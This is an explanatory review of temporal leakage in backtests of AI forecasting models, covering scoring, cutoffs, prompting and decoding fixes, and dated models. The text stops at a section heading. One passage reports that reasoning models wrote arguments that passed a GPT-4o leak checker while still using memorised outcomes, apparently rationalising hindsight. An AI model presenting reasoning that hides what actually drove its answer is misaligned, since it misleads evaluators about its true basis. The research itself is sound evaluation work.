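# Temporal leakage and overfitting in retrospective evaluations of AI forecasters

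## What a retrospective test of a forecaster measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month or whether a drug will win approval this year. Researchers test the accuracy of these estimates in two ways. In a live test, they ask about events that have not happened yet and compare the answers with the outcomes once they are known. In a backtest, they ask the model to forecast as if from a past date, using events whose outcomes are already on record, so they can score the answers immediately. The term comes from finance, where analysts use past prices to calculate what an investment rule would have earned.

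Zou and colleagues built Autocast, an early backtest of language models, in 2022 from resolved questions and news articles published before each forecast date. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues had a model look up news articles and reason over them, and its forecasts came close to the accuracy of human crowds. Backtesting has been common since, but it is easy to get wrong because a model's training data may include text written after the pretended forecast date that mentions how the event turned out. Temporal leakage is any route by which information from after that date reaches the forecast.

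### Questions and scores

The simplest forecasting question is a yes-or-no question with a rule that names the source and date for settling it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, ask whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The forecaster has to answer as of 1 July 2026. The question is settled, or "resolves", when the Office for National Statistics publishes its figure on 13 August. The quarter is over by 1 July, but the answer is still a forecast because the estimate is not yet public.

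ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms. Some of these are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. ForecastBench generates the other half by applying templates to regularly updated statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples of questions ranging from whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record a month later to whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

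The forecaster gives a probability *p*. Write *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the two, averaged over the *N* questions in the test:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

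When the error is squared, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property strictly proper.

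A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who always gives an event's true base rate *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips and less than 0.05 for events that happen one time in twenty. On Wang and colleagues' main set of 287 questions, the best system (OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with a search tool) had a Brier score of about 0.173. In another of their sets, of 300 questions from March 2026, only 22% of the answers were yes. A forecaster who knew that share and gave it as the probability for every question would also have scored about 0.173.

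One remedy is to compare the model with people who faced the same question at the same moment. If *c* is the crowd forecast, meaning the market price or the pooled probability of a group of forecasters at that date, the gain over the crowd is

$$(c - y)^2 - (p - y)^2$$

and a positive number means that the model did better. With the crowd at 0.6 and the model at 0.7, the gain is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if it does not. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, score models in this way. The catch is that many questions have no crowd. Of Wang and colleagues' 287, only 54 correspond to a contract on Polymarket, a large prediction market.

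### Three dates

Whether a backtest can be trusted depends first on the order of three dates. The *as-of date* is the past date from which the forecaster must answer, using only information published before it. The *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the model's training data. The *resolution date* is the day the named source settles the question.

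Suppose a tester sets the as-of date at 1 March 2026 and picks GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Question A resolves on 10 April and question B on 13 August.

```
as-of date      A resolves      training cutoff      B resolves
1 March         10 April        30 April             13 August
|---------------|---------------|--------------------|-------->
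|<---- outcome exposed -------->|<---- outcome clean -------->
```

Question A is exposed because reports of its outcome date from before the cutoff, so the training text may contain them. Exposure doesn't prove leakage, since the training text may not include those reports, or the model may have retained nothing of an obscure result. Question B is clean because nothing written before 30 April can report what happened in August. Zhang and Stadie also use the cutoff to separate exposed questions from clean ones.

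Even on a clean question, a model may have information that forecasters lacked on the as-of date. GPT-6 Astra's training text runs two months past the as-of date of question B, so the model may have seen news from March and April that no forecaster had on 1 March, although the outcome itself has not leaked. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing an as-of date, 1 July 2026, that falls after the training cutoffs of the models they compare, though they had to estimate several of these cutoffs because the developers do not state them. The label "clean" also covers only training. A system with unrestricted web search can look up the answer to question B today, whatever its cutoff.

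Testers can also pick the wrong date for the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether large cancer trials would run to completion. Keeping only trials whose results were posted on the public registry after the models' cutoffs does not ensure clean questions, because the posting date is not the date of the outcome, and the models recalled many of the outcomes. The relevant date is the earliest one on which the outcome could have appeared in writing. In the UK growth example, this is the day the figure is published, which comes after the event, while for a cancer trial it can be long before the official posting.

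### The forecast that a backtest tries to recover

A backtest tries to estimate the probability that the system would have given on the as-of date, with only the information then public. Nobody observed that probability, and *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as counterfactual. The paper adds that no other forecast was ever useful, since this is the one that a trader or an analyst could have acted on at the time.

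Let *p*\* be the probability the system would have given on the as-of date, and *p* the probability it gives in the backtest. The score is computed from *p*, so it is the score the tester wants only if *p* = *p*\*. In a live test the two are equal because no information about the outcome exists when the system answers. In a backtest the tester has to assume they are equal, and justify that assumption by controlling what the model learned in training and what it can look up. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after the as-of date, so for them *p*\* has to mean the probability the system would have given if it had existed then.

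Ye and colleagues illustrate the difference with the 2022 football World Cup. A model asked today who will win it is almost certain toaim for Argentina, because its training text includes accounts of the final. During the tournament, Argentina lost a group match to Saudi Arabia and its market price fell sharply. If a model limited to that week's information had given Argentina a 15% chance, its Brier score would be (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, a poor score. A model that recalls the result and answers 0.99 scores 0.0001, but this second score measures memory and doesn't indicate how well the model would forecast the next World Cup.

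Older forecasting methods seldom raised this difficulty. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, an account by a company that sells AI forecasts, gives the example of a simple investment rule: buy companies valued at less than ten times last year's earnings. Anyone can test this rule on the prices of any past year, because it contains no knowledge of the world. Human traders can't be tested this way, because nobody can say what they would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote without being influenced by knowing the result. Investors therefore judge traders on the returns they go on to earn. A language model is software, like the rule, but it contains knowledge of the past, as a trader's memory does.

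Machine-learning researchers have long worried about a similar problem, test-set contamination, in which test items appear in the training data. A model trained on a test's questions and answers will do well on that test. Temporal leakage can occur even when the training data contain none of the test questions. In Zhang and Stadie's account, later events settle a question and also produce news reports, commentary and encyclopedia entries, which developers then use for training. The model gains information about the answer from those texts.

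The usual defences therefore miss this leakage. Searching the training data for the wording of the test questions will turn up nothing. Writing fresh questions, the standard cure for a contaminated exam, doesn't help either, because a question written today about an event from before the cutoff is as exposed as an old one. A backtest is clean only if the events it asks about happened after the cutoff.

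### Why researchers do not simply wait

Live tests avoid these problems, but they are slow. ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks, and Bastani and colleagues found that it takes around 50 days of forecasts to estimate a model's accuracy reliably, so a new model doesn't appear on the main leaderboard until then. Some questions take years to resolve. A team that wants to know whether a new prompt or a better search tool improves its forecasts cannot wait seven weeks after every change.

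Live tests give results faster when their questions resolve soon. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes two such tests: FutureX, which covers events due within the following week, and Polymarket-Sim, which each day takes 30 questions that resolve the next day. These tests only measure forecasts up to a week ahead, and it is not obvious that skill at those carries over to forecasts a year ahead.

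Live tests also make it hard to compare systems. Those that enter in different months answer different questions, and one month may be easier than another. ForecastBench corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of each question, but its comparisons depend heavily on these estimates. Its human baseline comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who answered in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with them, so Bastani and colleagues had to link the two through other models whose questions overlapped. Two years after the superforecasters had answered, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* still relied on that round, with the warning that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time.

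A backtest gives every system the same questions on the same day. Wang and colleagues put their 287 questions to eight models under four conditions: no search, a stored archive, a filtered web search, and the archive and web search together. They could score each of the more than 9,000 forecasts as soon as it came in. They could also see what each source of information added, because only the information sources differed between conditions. A live test can run the same comparison once, but researchers who want to add a fifth condition a month later have to start again with new questions.

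### The shrinking window

Clean questions for a given model must resolve after its training cutoff and before the day of the test. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that this window was narrowing because developers were training on increasingly recent text and replacing their models faster.

The models of 2026 fit that description. In August 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023, about nine months earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, a gap of a little over four months. The *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 and 1 September, a gap of two months. GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, has a cutoff at the end of April, a gap of four to five months. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, then, a tester had two months of clean events, and no question with an as-of date after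 the cutoff could look further than two months ahead.

The window widens again as a model ages, but the model becomes less important over the same months. Fable 5.1, for example, appeared twelve weeks after Fable 5. An older model has a longer window but is a weaker forecaster, and FutureSearch considers the loss of quality drastic. Wang and colleagues note that a question set also expires once developers train models past its as-of date, so they built software to produce new sets.

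According to Paleka and colleagues, a narrow window leaves fewer questions, which makes scores noisier. It also limits the questions to the near future, where success may not predict success at longer range. If developers begin to update their models continuously, there may be no window left.

### How a backtest can mislead

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which reports a backtest on announced company takeovers, lists training cutoffs, date-restricted search and question selection as three sources of leakage. A model may have learned the answer to a question that resolved after its stated training cutoff, because that date is only a rough guide to what the model has learned. Date-restricted search can leak answers because a page with an old date may contain newer text, and a search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. Question selection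 can cause logical leakage, in which the fact that a question has already resolved reveals how it resolved.

Paleka and colleagues note that a model may find the crowd's own forecast, in training text or through search, and copy it, which makes a comparison with the crowd circular. A backtest can also mislead even when nothing has leaked. If someone tests many systems on the same questions and reports the best one, its score partly reflects luck. The danger is greater when many of the questions depend on a single event, such as a presidential election, because a system that bet on the eventual winner will get most of them right.

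## Outcomes the model learned in training

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces. The weights hold what the model retained from its training text, and they don't change when a tester picks an as-of date in the past. If the training text runs beyond that date, later information can influence a forecast even when the model can't search for it.

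Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, distinguish memorisation from leakage because a model that has stored an outcome does not always use it. A model has memorised a fact if it can give that fact when a question sets no date restriction. The model leaks the fact only if it uses it to answer a question whose cutoff date is earlier than the fact. When testing forecasts about single events, the researchers first checked which facts each model had memorised, then looked for leakage only among those.

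### Recall and absorbed evidence

A model can recall the outcome itself, as in the World Cup example, but it can also learn later evidence that points to the outcome. Suppose a tester sets the as-of date at December 2019 and asks for an airline's revenue in 2020. The model may not have retained that figure, but its training data included a great deal about the pandemic, so an accurate forecast of low revenue would be due to hindsight. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 had to identify risks from companies' pre-pandemic earnings calls and sometimes named Covid.

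In a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane and colleagues measured how much a language model mixes first estimates of economic growth with later revisions. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate and revise it afterwards, so a forecaster at the time had only the first estimate. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to recall US growth in each quarter without searching. They asked each question ten times, averaged the answers, and calculated which mixture of first and revised figures came closest to those averages for the years 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the first estimate, the best mixture was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. When they asked for the revised figure, it was 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate.

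A model may recall a quarter's economic growth as a mix of the original and revised figures, probably because its training text describes the same quarter in documents from different years, many without a clear date. In a backtest, the model would then start from a growth figure that partly includes revisions nobody had seen at the time.

Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model used knowledge of the following quarter. They told it to ignore everything after the quarter it was asked about, then checked whether its errors still tracked the next quarter's surprise (actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected). A simple regression showed no link. When they controlled for current and past growth and the professionals' expectation, they found a link in 1960–1989 and in 1990–2024 excluding the pandemic year 2020, but not in the full sample. They treat this as preliminary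 evidence, which seems right because the result depends on the choice of controls.

### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

Questions about events after the training cutoff avoid the problem if the cutoff is correct, but Paleka and colleagues warn against assuming that it is. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some, such as Mistral, publish none. A stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web pages, books and other text. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. They may collect this material months later, from people who have followed the news.

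A model can also receive recent facts after training. A chatbot's system prompt, the instructions its developer places before every conversation, may mention current events. The system prompt of Anthropic's app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the Claude model using it had a cutoff of November 2024.

Paleka and colleagues found that the stated cutoff of October 2023 may be incorrect for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When they asked the model when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they asked again after adding a line to the system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on 8 November, after the stated October cutoff.

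In a footnote, Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm a leak, because the press was already discussing a visit by Xi in October 2023 and the model could have guessed the most likely date. The example therefore does not prove that the cutoff was wrong. But since one added line turned the model's denial into a correct answer, such a denial is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

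Knowledge also declines before the cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that for most of their economic series, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors roughly doubled over the year before its April 2024 cutoff. They suggest that less text about those months existed when the developer gathered the training data, because books and academic papers appear long after the events they discuss. The cutoff is therefore gradual, and the training data may include some text from after the stated date.

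The release date is a firmer limit, because a model cannot have learned from text written after its developer finished training it. Most developers leave a model's weights unchanged after release and give any new weights a new version name, so the limit holds for a named version, though not for later edits to its system prompt. Paleka and colleagues also consider a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, which may be enough in practice. The buffer achieves little for models released soon after their cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 has a gap of two months, so a three-month buffer would end after its release date. GPT-6 Astra has a longer gap, so the same buffer would let the tester use a month or two of events from before the release, but the tester would have to trust that the fine-tuning data contained nothing about them.

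The stricter rule leaves no clean events on the day a model comes out, so the tester has to wait for some to happen, much as in a live test.

### Telling the model to forget

If testers could make a model ignore what it learned after the as-of date, they could use every resolved question again. The simplest approach is to tell the model in the prompt to use only knowledge from before a given date. To obey, the model has to recall when each fact became public, and Crane and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet unreliable at this. For a typical past date, it had a good chance of treating some major economic figure as already published when it was not. When they reworded the prompt so that the model would give fewer release dates that were too late, it gave more that were too early.

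Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether the instruction works for forecasting. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, up to 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before all nine models' cutoffs, so the answers might have been in every model's training data. The other 276 were supposed to have resolved after the latest cutoff. Each model answered every question three times, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

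The models forecast the older questions much better than the newer ones, though they would have done about equally well on both if the instruction had worked. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models retain elections and wars more firmly because so many texts cover them.

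They sorted at least one question into the wrong group. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro a cutoff of January 2025, but their examples of questions beyond its knowledge include whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Mistakes like this would make the measured gap too small, because they put exposed questions into the supposedly clean group.

A more serious worry is that the newer questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this using human forecasts made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. The human forecasters had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. When given the instruction, the models had a gap of 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the type of model and prompt, so difficulty can explain only a small part of it.

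They also compared two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put at January 2025, may have been trained on the answers, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, should not have been. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it was not the better forecaster in general. The difference of 0.068 on the 2024 questions is good evidence of leakage, although part of it may come from DeepSeek-V3.2's training on several more months of ordinary news.

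Li and colleagues then asked the models to reason step by step before answering, hoping this would keep them to permitted facts. With the cutoff instruction in place, the added reasoning barely changed the scores. The gap remained even though GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for facts from after the pretended cutoff and passed more than 98% of the arguments. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 94% of a sample of 36.

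In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, with the explanation that wars like this one seldom reach a ceasefire within a year. A good forecaster might have written the same in early 2023, so a reader cannot tell from a single answer whether the model drew on the outcome. The leak becomes visible only in average scores over many questions.

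The three models trained specifically to reason produced the cleanest arguments and had the largest gaps. Their gap was 0.086 when they answered directly and 0.097 when they reasoned step by step, compared with 0.064 and 0.067 for the other six models. Li and colleagues propose that rewarding both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions during training teaches a model to justify an outcome it has already memorised. This explanation is a guess, and the three models may simply have memorised more.

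Instructions suppress some kinds of knowledge far better than others, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025). They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 with three sets of questions:

- **Facts.** Asked who the US president is, with a pretended cutoff in 2022, a model should answer Joe Biden. On questions like this, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time.
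- **Word meanings.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70%.
- **Consequences of later events.** With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the postponement to 2021 came from a pandemic that nobody had foreseen. Here the success rate was only 19.2%.

Most forecasting questions resemble the one about the Olympics because later events affect the answer but aren't mentioned in the question. Reasoning models did much better than the others on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. These results don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. A model can answer the Olympics question correctly by working out that the pandemic came after the cutoff and undoing its effect on the schedule.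 But a forecast has no scheduled answer to recover, and the model has no record of the probability it would have given without knowing the outcome.

Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their pretended cutoff in a short sentence and then list relevant facts with their years before answering. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions about consequences from 50.5% to 66.4%, whereas ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved it to 25.1%. In an easier test, Llama 3.3 had to deny that a war, battle or other event had occurred if it came after the pretended cutoff. Even with the best prompt, the model failed about one time in ten.

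Telling a model not to use later information can also distort its forecasts. Liu and colleagues asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies one year after the as-of date, and counted any forecast within 3% of the true price as a leak. Adding this instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 87% to 7%, but it also increased the average distance between the model's forecasts and those of human analysts from $72 to $491. Part of the drop in leakage therefore came from implausible forecasts. A backtest that used them, like one that used leaked prices, wouldn't show what the model would have forecast at the time.

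In another of their tests, the models had to date events that nobody could have predicted, such as a shipwreck. With the instruction, GPT-4o still gave the exact date for 38% of events that came a week after the as-of date. The rate fell to 9.5% at one month and 3.5% at one year, so forecasts over short horizons were the most exposed to leakage. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a tester would have to show this before relying on it.

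### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

A tester can check the facts a model cites instead of trusting it to follow an instruction. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits a model's written reasoning into single factual claims and sorts them by type. Claims that state the outcome, such as "the Court ruled 6–3", or describe its consequences are always leaks. Definitions and permanent background facts, such as the number of judges on the Court, never are. For claims about events, measurements and publications, a program searches for the earliest date on which anyone could have verified them. For example, Kevin Durant's scoring average for the 2018–19 basketball season could first be verified in April 2019, when the season's statistics became final.

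Some claims matter more than others, so Zhang and colleagues weight each by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. They give the model the claims one at a time and record how much each addition changes the forecast. A claim's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the claims could arrive. (They estimate it from 100 random orders, because the number of possible orders is usually enormous.) Write φ for a claim's Shapley value and *ℓ* = 1 if the claim is a leak and 0 if it is not. The leaked share of the reasoning is then

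$$\frac{\sum_i |\varphi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\varphi_i|}$$

Suppose a model gives a petitioner a 50% chance of winning a case when it has no claims. A leaked claim alone raises this to 90%, a legitimate claim alone to 60%, and both together to 95%. The leaked claim adds 40 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 37.5 points. The legitimate claim adds 10 or 5 points, so its Shapley value is 7.5. Half of the claims are leaked, but the leaked share of the 45-point increase is 37.5/45, or 83%.

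Zhang and colleagues also built TimeSPEC, a system that uses these checks to produce a new forecast. A model searches for sources from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons. The system then removes every claim that fails the date check. The model writes a new draft from the remaining claims and further searches, and the system checks that draft too. The final forecast may use only claims that passed.

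TimeSPEC was compared with two simpler prompts, all run on Claude Sonnet 4. In one task the model ranked five shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, and in another it estimated basketball players' salaries.

| Method | Shares: leaked part of reasoning | Shares: correlation with true ranking | Salaries: leaked part of reasoning | Salaries: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date mentioned | 17.1% | 0.543 | 24.0% | 25.6% |
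| Told to use only earlier information | 3.4% | 0.523 | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| TimeSPEC | 0.1% | 0.167 | 6.0% | 37.9% |

The results for shares show the audit's weakness. Telling the model to use only earlier information cut the leakage measured in its written claims by four-fifths, yet its rankings stayed almost as accurate. The pandemic strongly affected which shares did well in those months, so accurate rankings are themselves a sign of hindsight. If the accuracy had come from the written claims, it should have fallen with them. More likely, the model mostly stopped mentioning the pandemic but still ranked the shares as if it had read about it.

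The Shapley values cannot detect this because they divide up only the effect of the written claims. In the court example, the forecast started at 50% before the model received any claims. If the model had learned the ruling in training and therefore started at 80%, the audit would count none of the extra 30 points as a leak.

TimeSPEC's lower correlation of 0.167 suggests that rebuilding the forecast from approved claims removes much of the hindsight, but the correlation for a ranking made without hindsight is unknown. The system may have discarded useful reasoning along with the leaks. Its last step also relies on the same model following an instruction to combine the approved claims without using anything else it has stored. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaked information stays in the weights.

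### Suppressing recall and masking names

Other methods act on the model while it is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. A tester with access to these scores can lower the ones that depend on knowledge from after the forecast date.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small helper models. They train one on the material that the large model should forget and the other on material it may keep. The adjusted score of each token is

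$$\text{score}_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\text{score}_{\text{keep}} - \text{score}_{\text{forget}})$$

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. A token that the "forget" model favours loses points, and a token that both helpers rate alike keeps its score. Merchant and Levy used the method to make Google's Gemma 3 forget company takeovers, and its recall of them fell substantially with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. For a forecasting backtest, the "forget" model would have to cover everything relevant that happened after the as-of date, which is much harder to assemble than a list of takeovers. The method is also sensitive to format, because the correction can turn into noise when the helpers expect a differently formatted answer.

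FinCAD, a method that Li, Wang and Ma (2026) present in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, needs no helper models. It runs the same model twice. One run receives the financial data for a trading decision. The other receives no data, only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out whatever the model remembers about how the share price moved. FinCAD then subtracts the memory from the decision:

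$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose the run with data gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which makes "buy" 73% likely if these are the only options. The memory run gives them scores of 3 and 0, since the model learned in training that the price rose. With *α* = 0.5, the adjusted score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for "buy" and 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for "sell". The two are equally likely after the adjustment because memory accounted for the whole preference for "buy".

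FinCAD raises the correction strength *α* when the model is more confident about a date than it usually is for that company, which suggests that the model has memorized that period. A constant belief that Nvidia is a strong company does not trigger the correction.

Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD in simulated trading between 2010 and 2020. Starting with $100,000 and trading only Nvidia shares, the model Qwen2.5-14B ended with $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. Buying and holding the shares would have yielded $1,379,000, so FinCAD may have hurt the model simply by making it buy less of a rising share. The fall is therefore not clear evidence that FinCAD removed hindsight.

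Comparing rankings is more informative. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven models by their risk-adjusted returns on an S&P 500 fund, once for 2010–2020 and once for 2025, after all the models' stated cutoffs. If hindsight distorts the earlier ranking, removing it should bring the two rankings closer together. Their average correlation was 0.779 with no correction and 0.846 with FinCAD, but fell to 0.482 with a more strongly worded instruction to ignore the future. FinCAD's improvement is modest and comes from one fund, one year of post-cutoff data and a single run per model.

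They tested masking in the same way, replacing company and fund names with labels such as "company 1". The correlation fell to 0.547, worse than with no correction. Masking is meant to prevent recall by hiding what the question is about, but *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) warns that it may also damage the meaning of the text. This damage would be especially serious for forecasting questions. If the question is whether country A and country B will sign a ceasefire, a forecaster can't use anything they know about the war, including what was public on the as-of date.

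FinCAD removes only part of a model's memory of outcomes, and Li, Wang and Ma tested it on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. It also requires the model's token scores, so a tester who receives only text from a commercial model cannot use it in its current form.

### Models trained only on old text

A dated model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, cannot have learned later outcomes in training. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web pages. The researchers sorted the pages by the date a web crawler captured them. A page captured in 2015 may contain much older text, but it cannot contain anything written after 2015.

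Fine-tuning on modern sample answers would also bring in modern knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn each year's pages into about 60,000 questions and answers. A program then rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the source page nor on a list of connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This keeps later facts out of the wording, although current models still chose which pages and facts to use.

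To verify the cutoffs, Yan and colleagues measured how well each model predicts text from different periods. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Yan and colleagues gave the models company news headlines from every quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the model with the 2020 cutoff, perplexity reversed course around 2020 and then rose steadily, as one would expect if later news was unfamiliar. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs.

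This check would expose a large error in the cutoff, but a few stray documents would barely change an average over thousands of headlines. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes similar checks on models trained on historical text, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It combines a measure like perplexity with direct questions about the events, and concludes that failure to recall later events cannot rule out leakage. A model may have seen an event and be unable to recall it. A weak model that also fails on events from before its cutoff would pass such a test even if its training data included later text.

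Because dated models come in series, researchers can use them to measure the effect of hindsight directly. Yan and colleagues had theirs label 61,290 daily company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. For the clean labels, each year's headlines went to the model with the previous year's cutoff. For the labels with hindsight, all the headlines went to the 2024 model. They then related next-day returns *r* to both sets of labels:

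$$r = \beta_1\, s_{\text{clean}} + \beta_2\,(s_{\text{hindsight}} - s_{\text{clean}}) + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms allow for differences between companies and dates, and for chance. If hindsight adds nothing, *β*₂ should be zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the labels was associated with an extra next-day return of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points). The estimate was more than ten times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gain in overall predictive power was smaller. A one-standard-deviation increase in the clean labels was associated with 28.3 basis points of return, compared with 33.0 for the labels with hindsight.

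The 2024 model might have done better because it reads headlines better, without any hindsight. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained every model from scratch on about the same amount of text. The 2024 model did score slightly higher than the 2013 model on general language tests (41.8 against 39.4), so better reading may explain a small part of the difference.

The main objection to dated models is that they are too weak to stand in for the model under test. A model with 1.3 billion weights cannot show what GPT-6 Astra would have forecast. Yan and colleagues do not offer theirs as a replacement for leading models. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) likewise presents its dated series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs going back to 1999, as a conservative lower bound. The series' forecasts give a rough idea of what is possible without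 hindsight, and a better model might achieve more.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, argue that the weakness is mostly due to scale. They trained a dated series with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens, ten times as many as were used for each DatedGPT model. On seven tests of common sense and language understanding, their 2024 model averaged 58.1%, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT. They conclude that avoiding hindsight reduces performance very little. But in their own results, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, which Google trained without a date limit, averaged 69.2%. The 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 averaged 58.5%, about the same as the dated model four times its size.

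Merchant and Levy consider it too expensive to train a leading model just for backtests. They also point out that much of the text such models learn from is recent, so there may not be enough old text to train an equivalent model.

A tester also cannot measure the effect of hindsight in a small model and subtract it from a large model's score, because the effect varies between models. When Yan and colleagues repeated their headline test on other dated model series, the extra return ranged from undetectable for ChronoGPT to 40.1 basis points for the 4-billion-parameter model from Kelly and colleagues.

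## How much leakage raises a score

Testers who cannot remove leaked knowledge from a model can try to measure how much it raises the model's score. They usually compare the model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after it. If the model did much better on the older questions, they conclude that it learned some of the answers in training, and if the scores are about equal, they treat the backtest as free of leakage.

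### Clean models that fail the check

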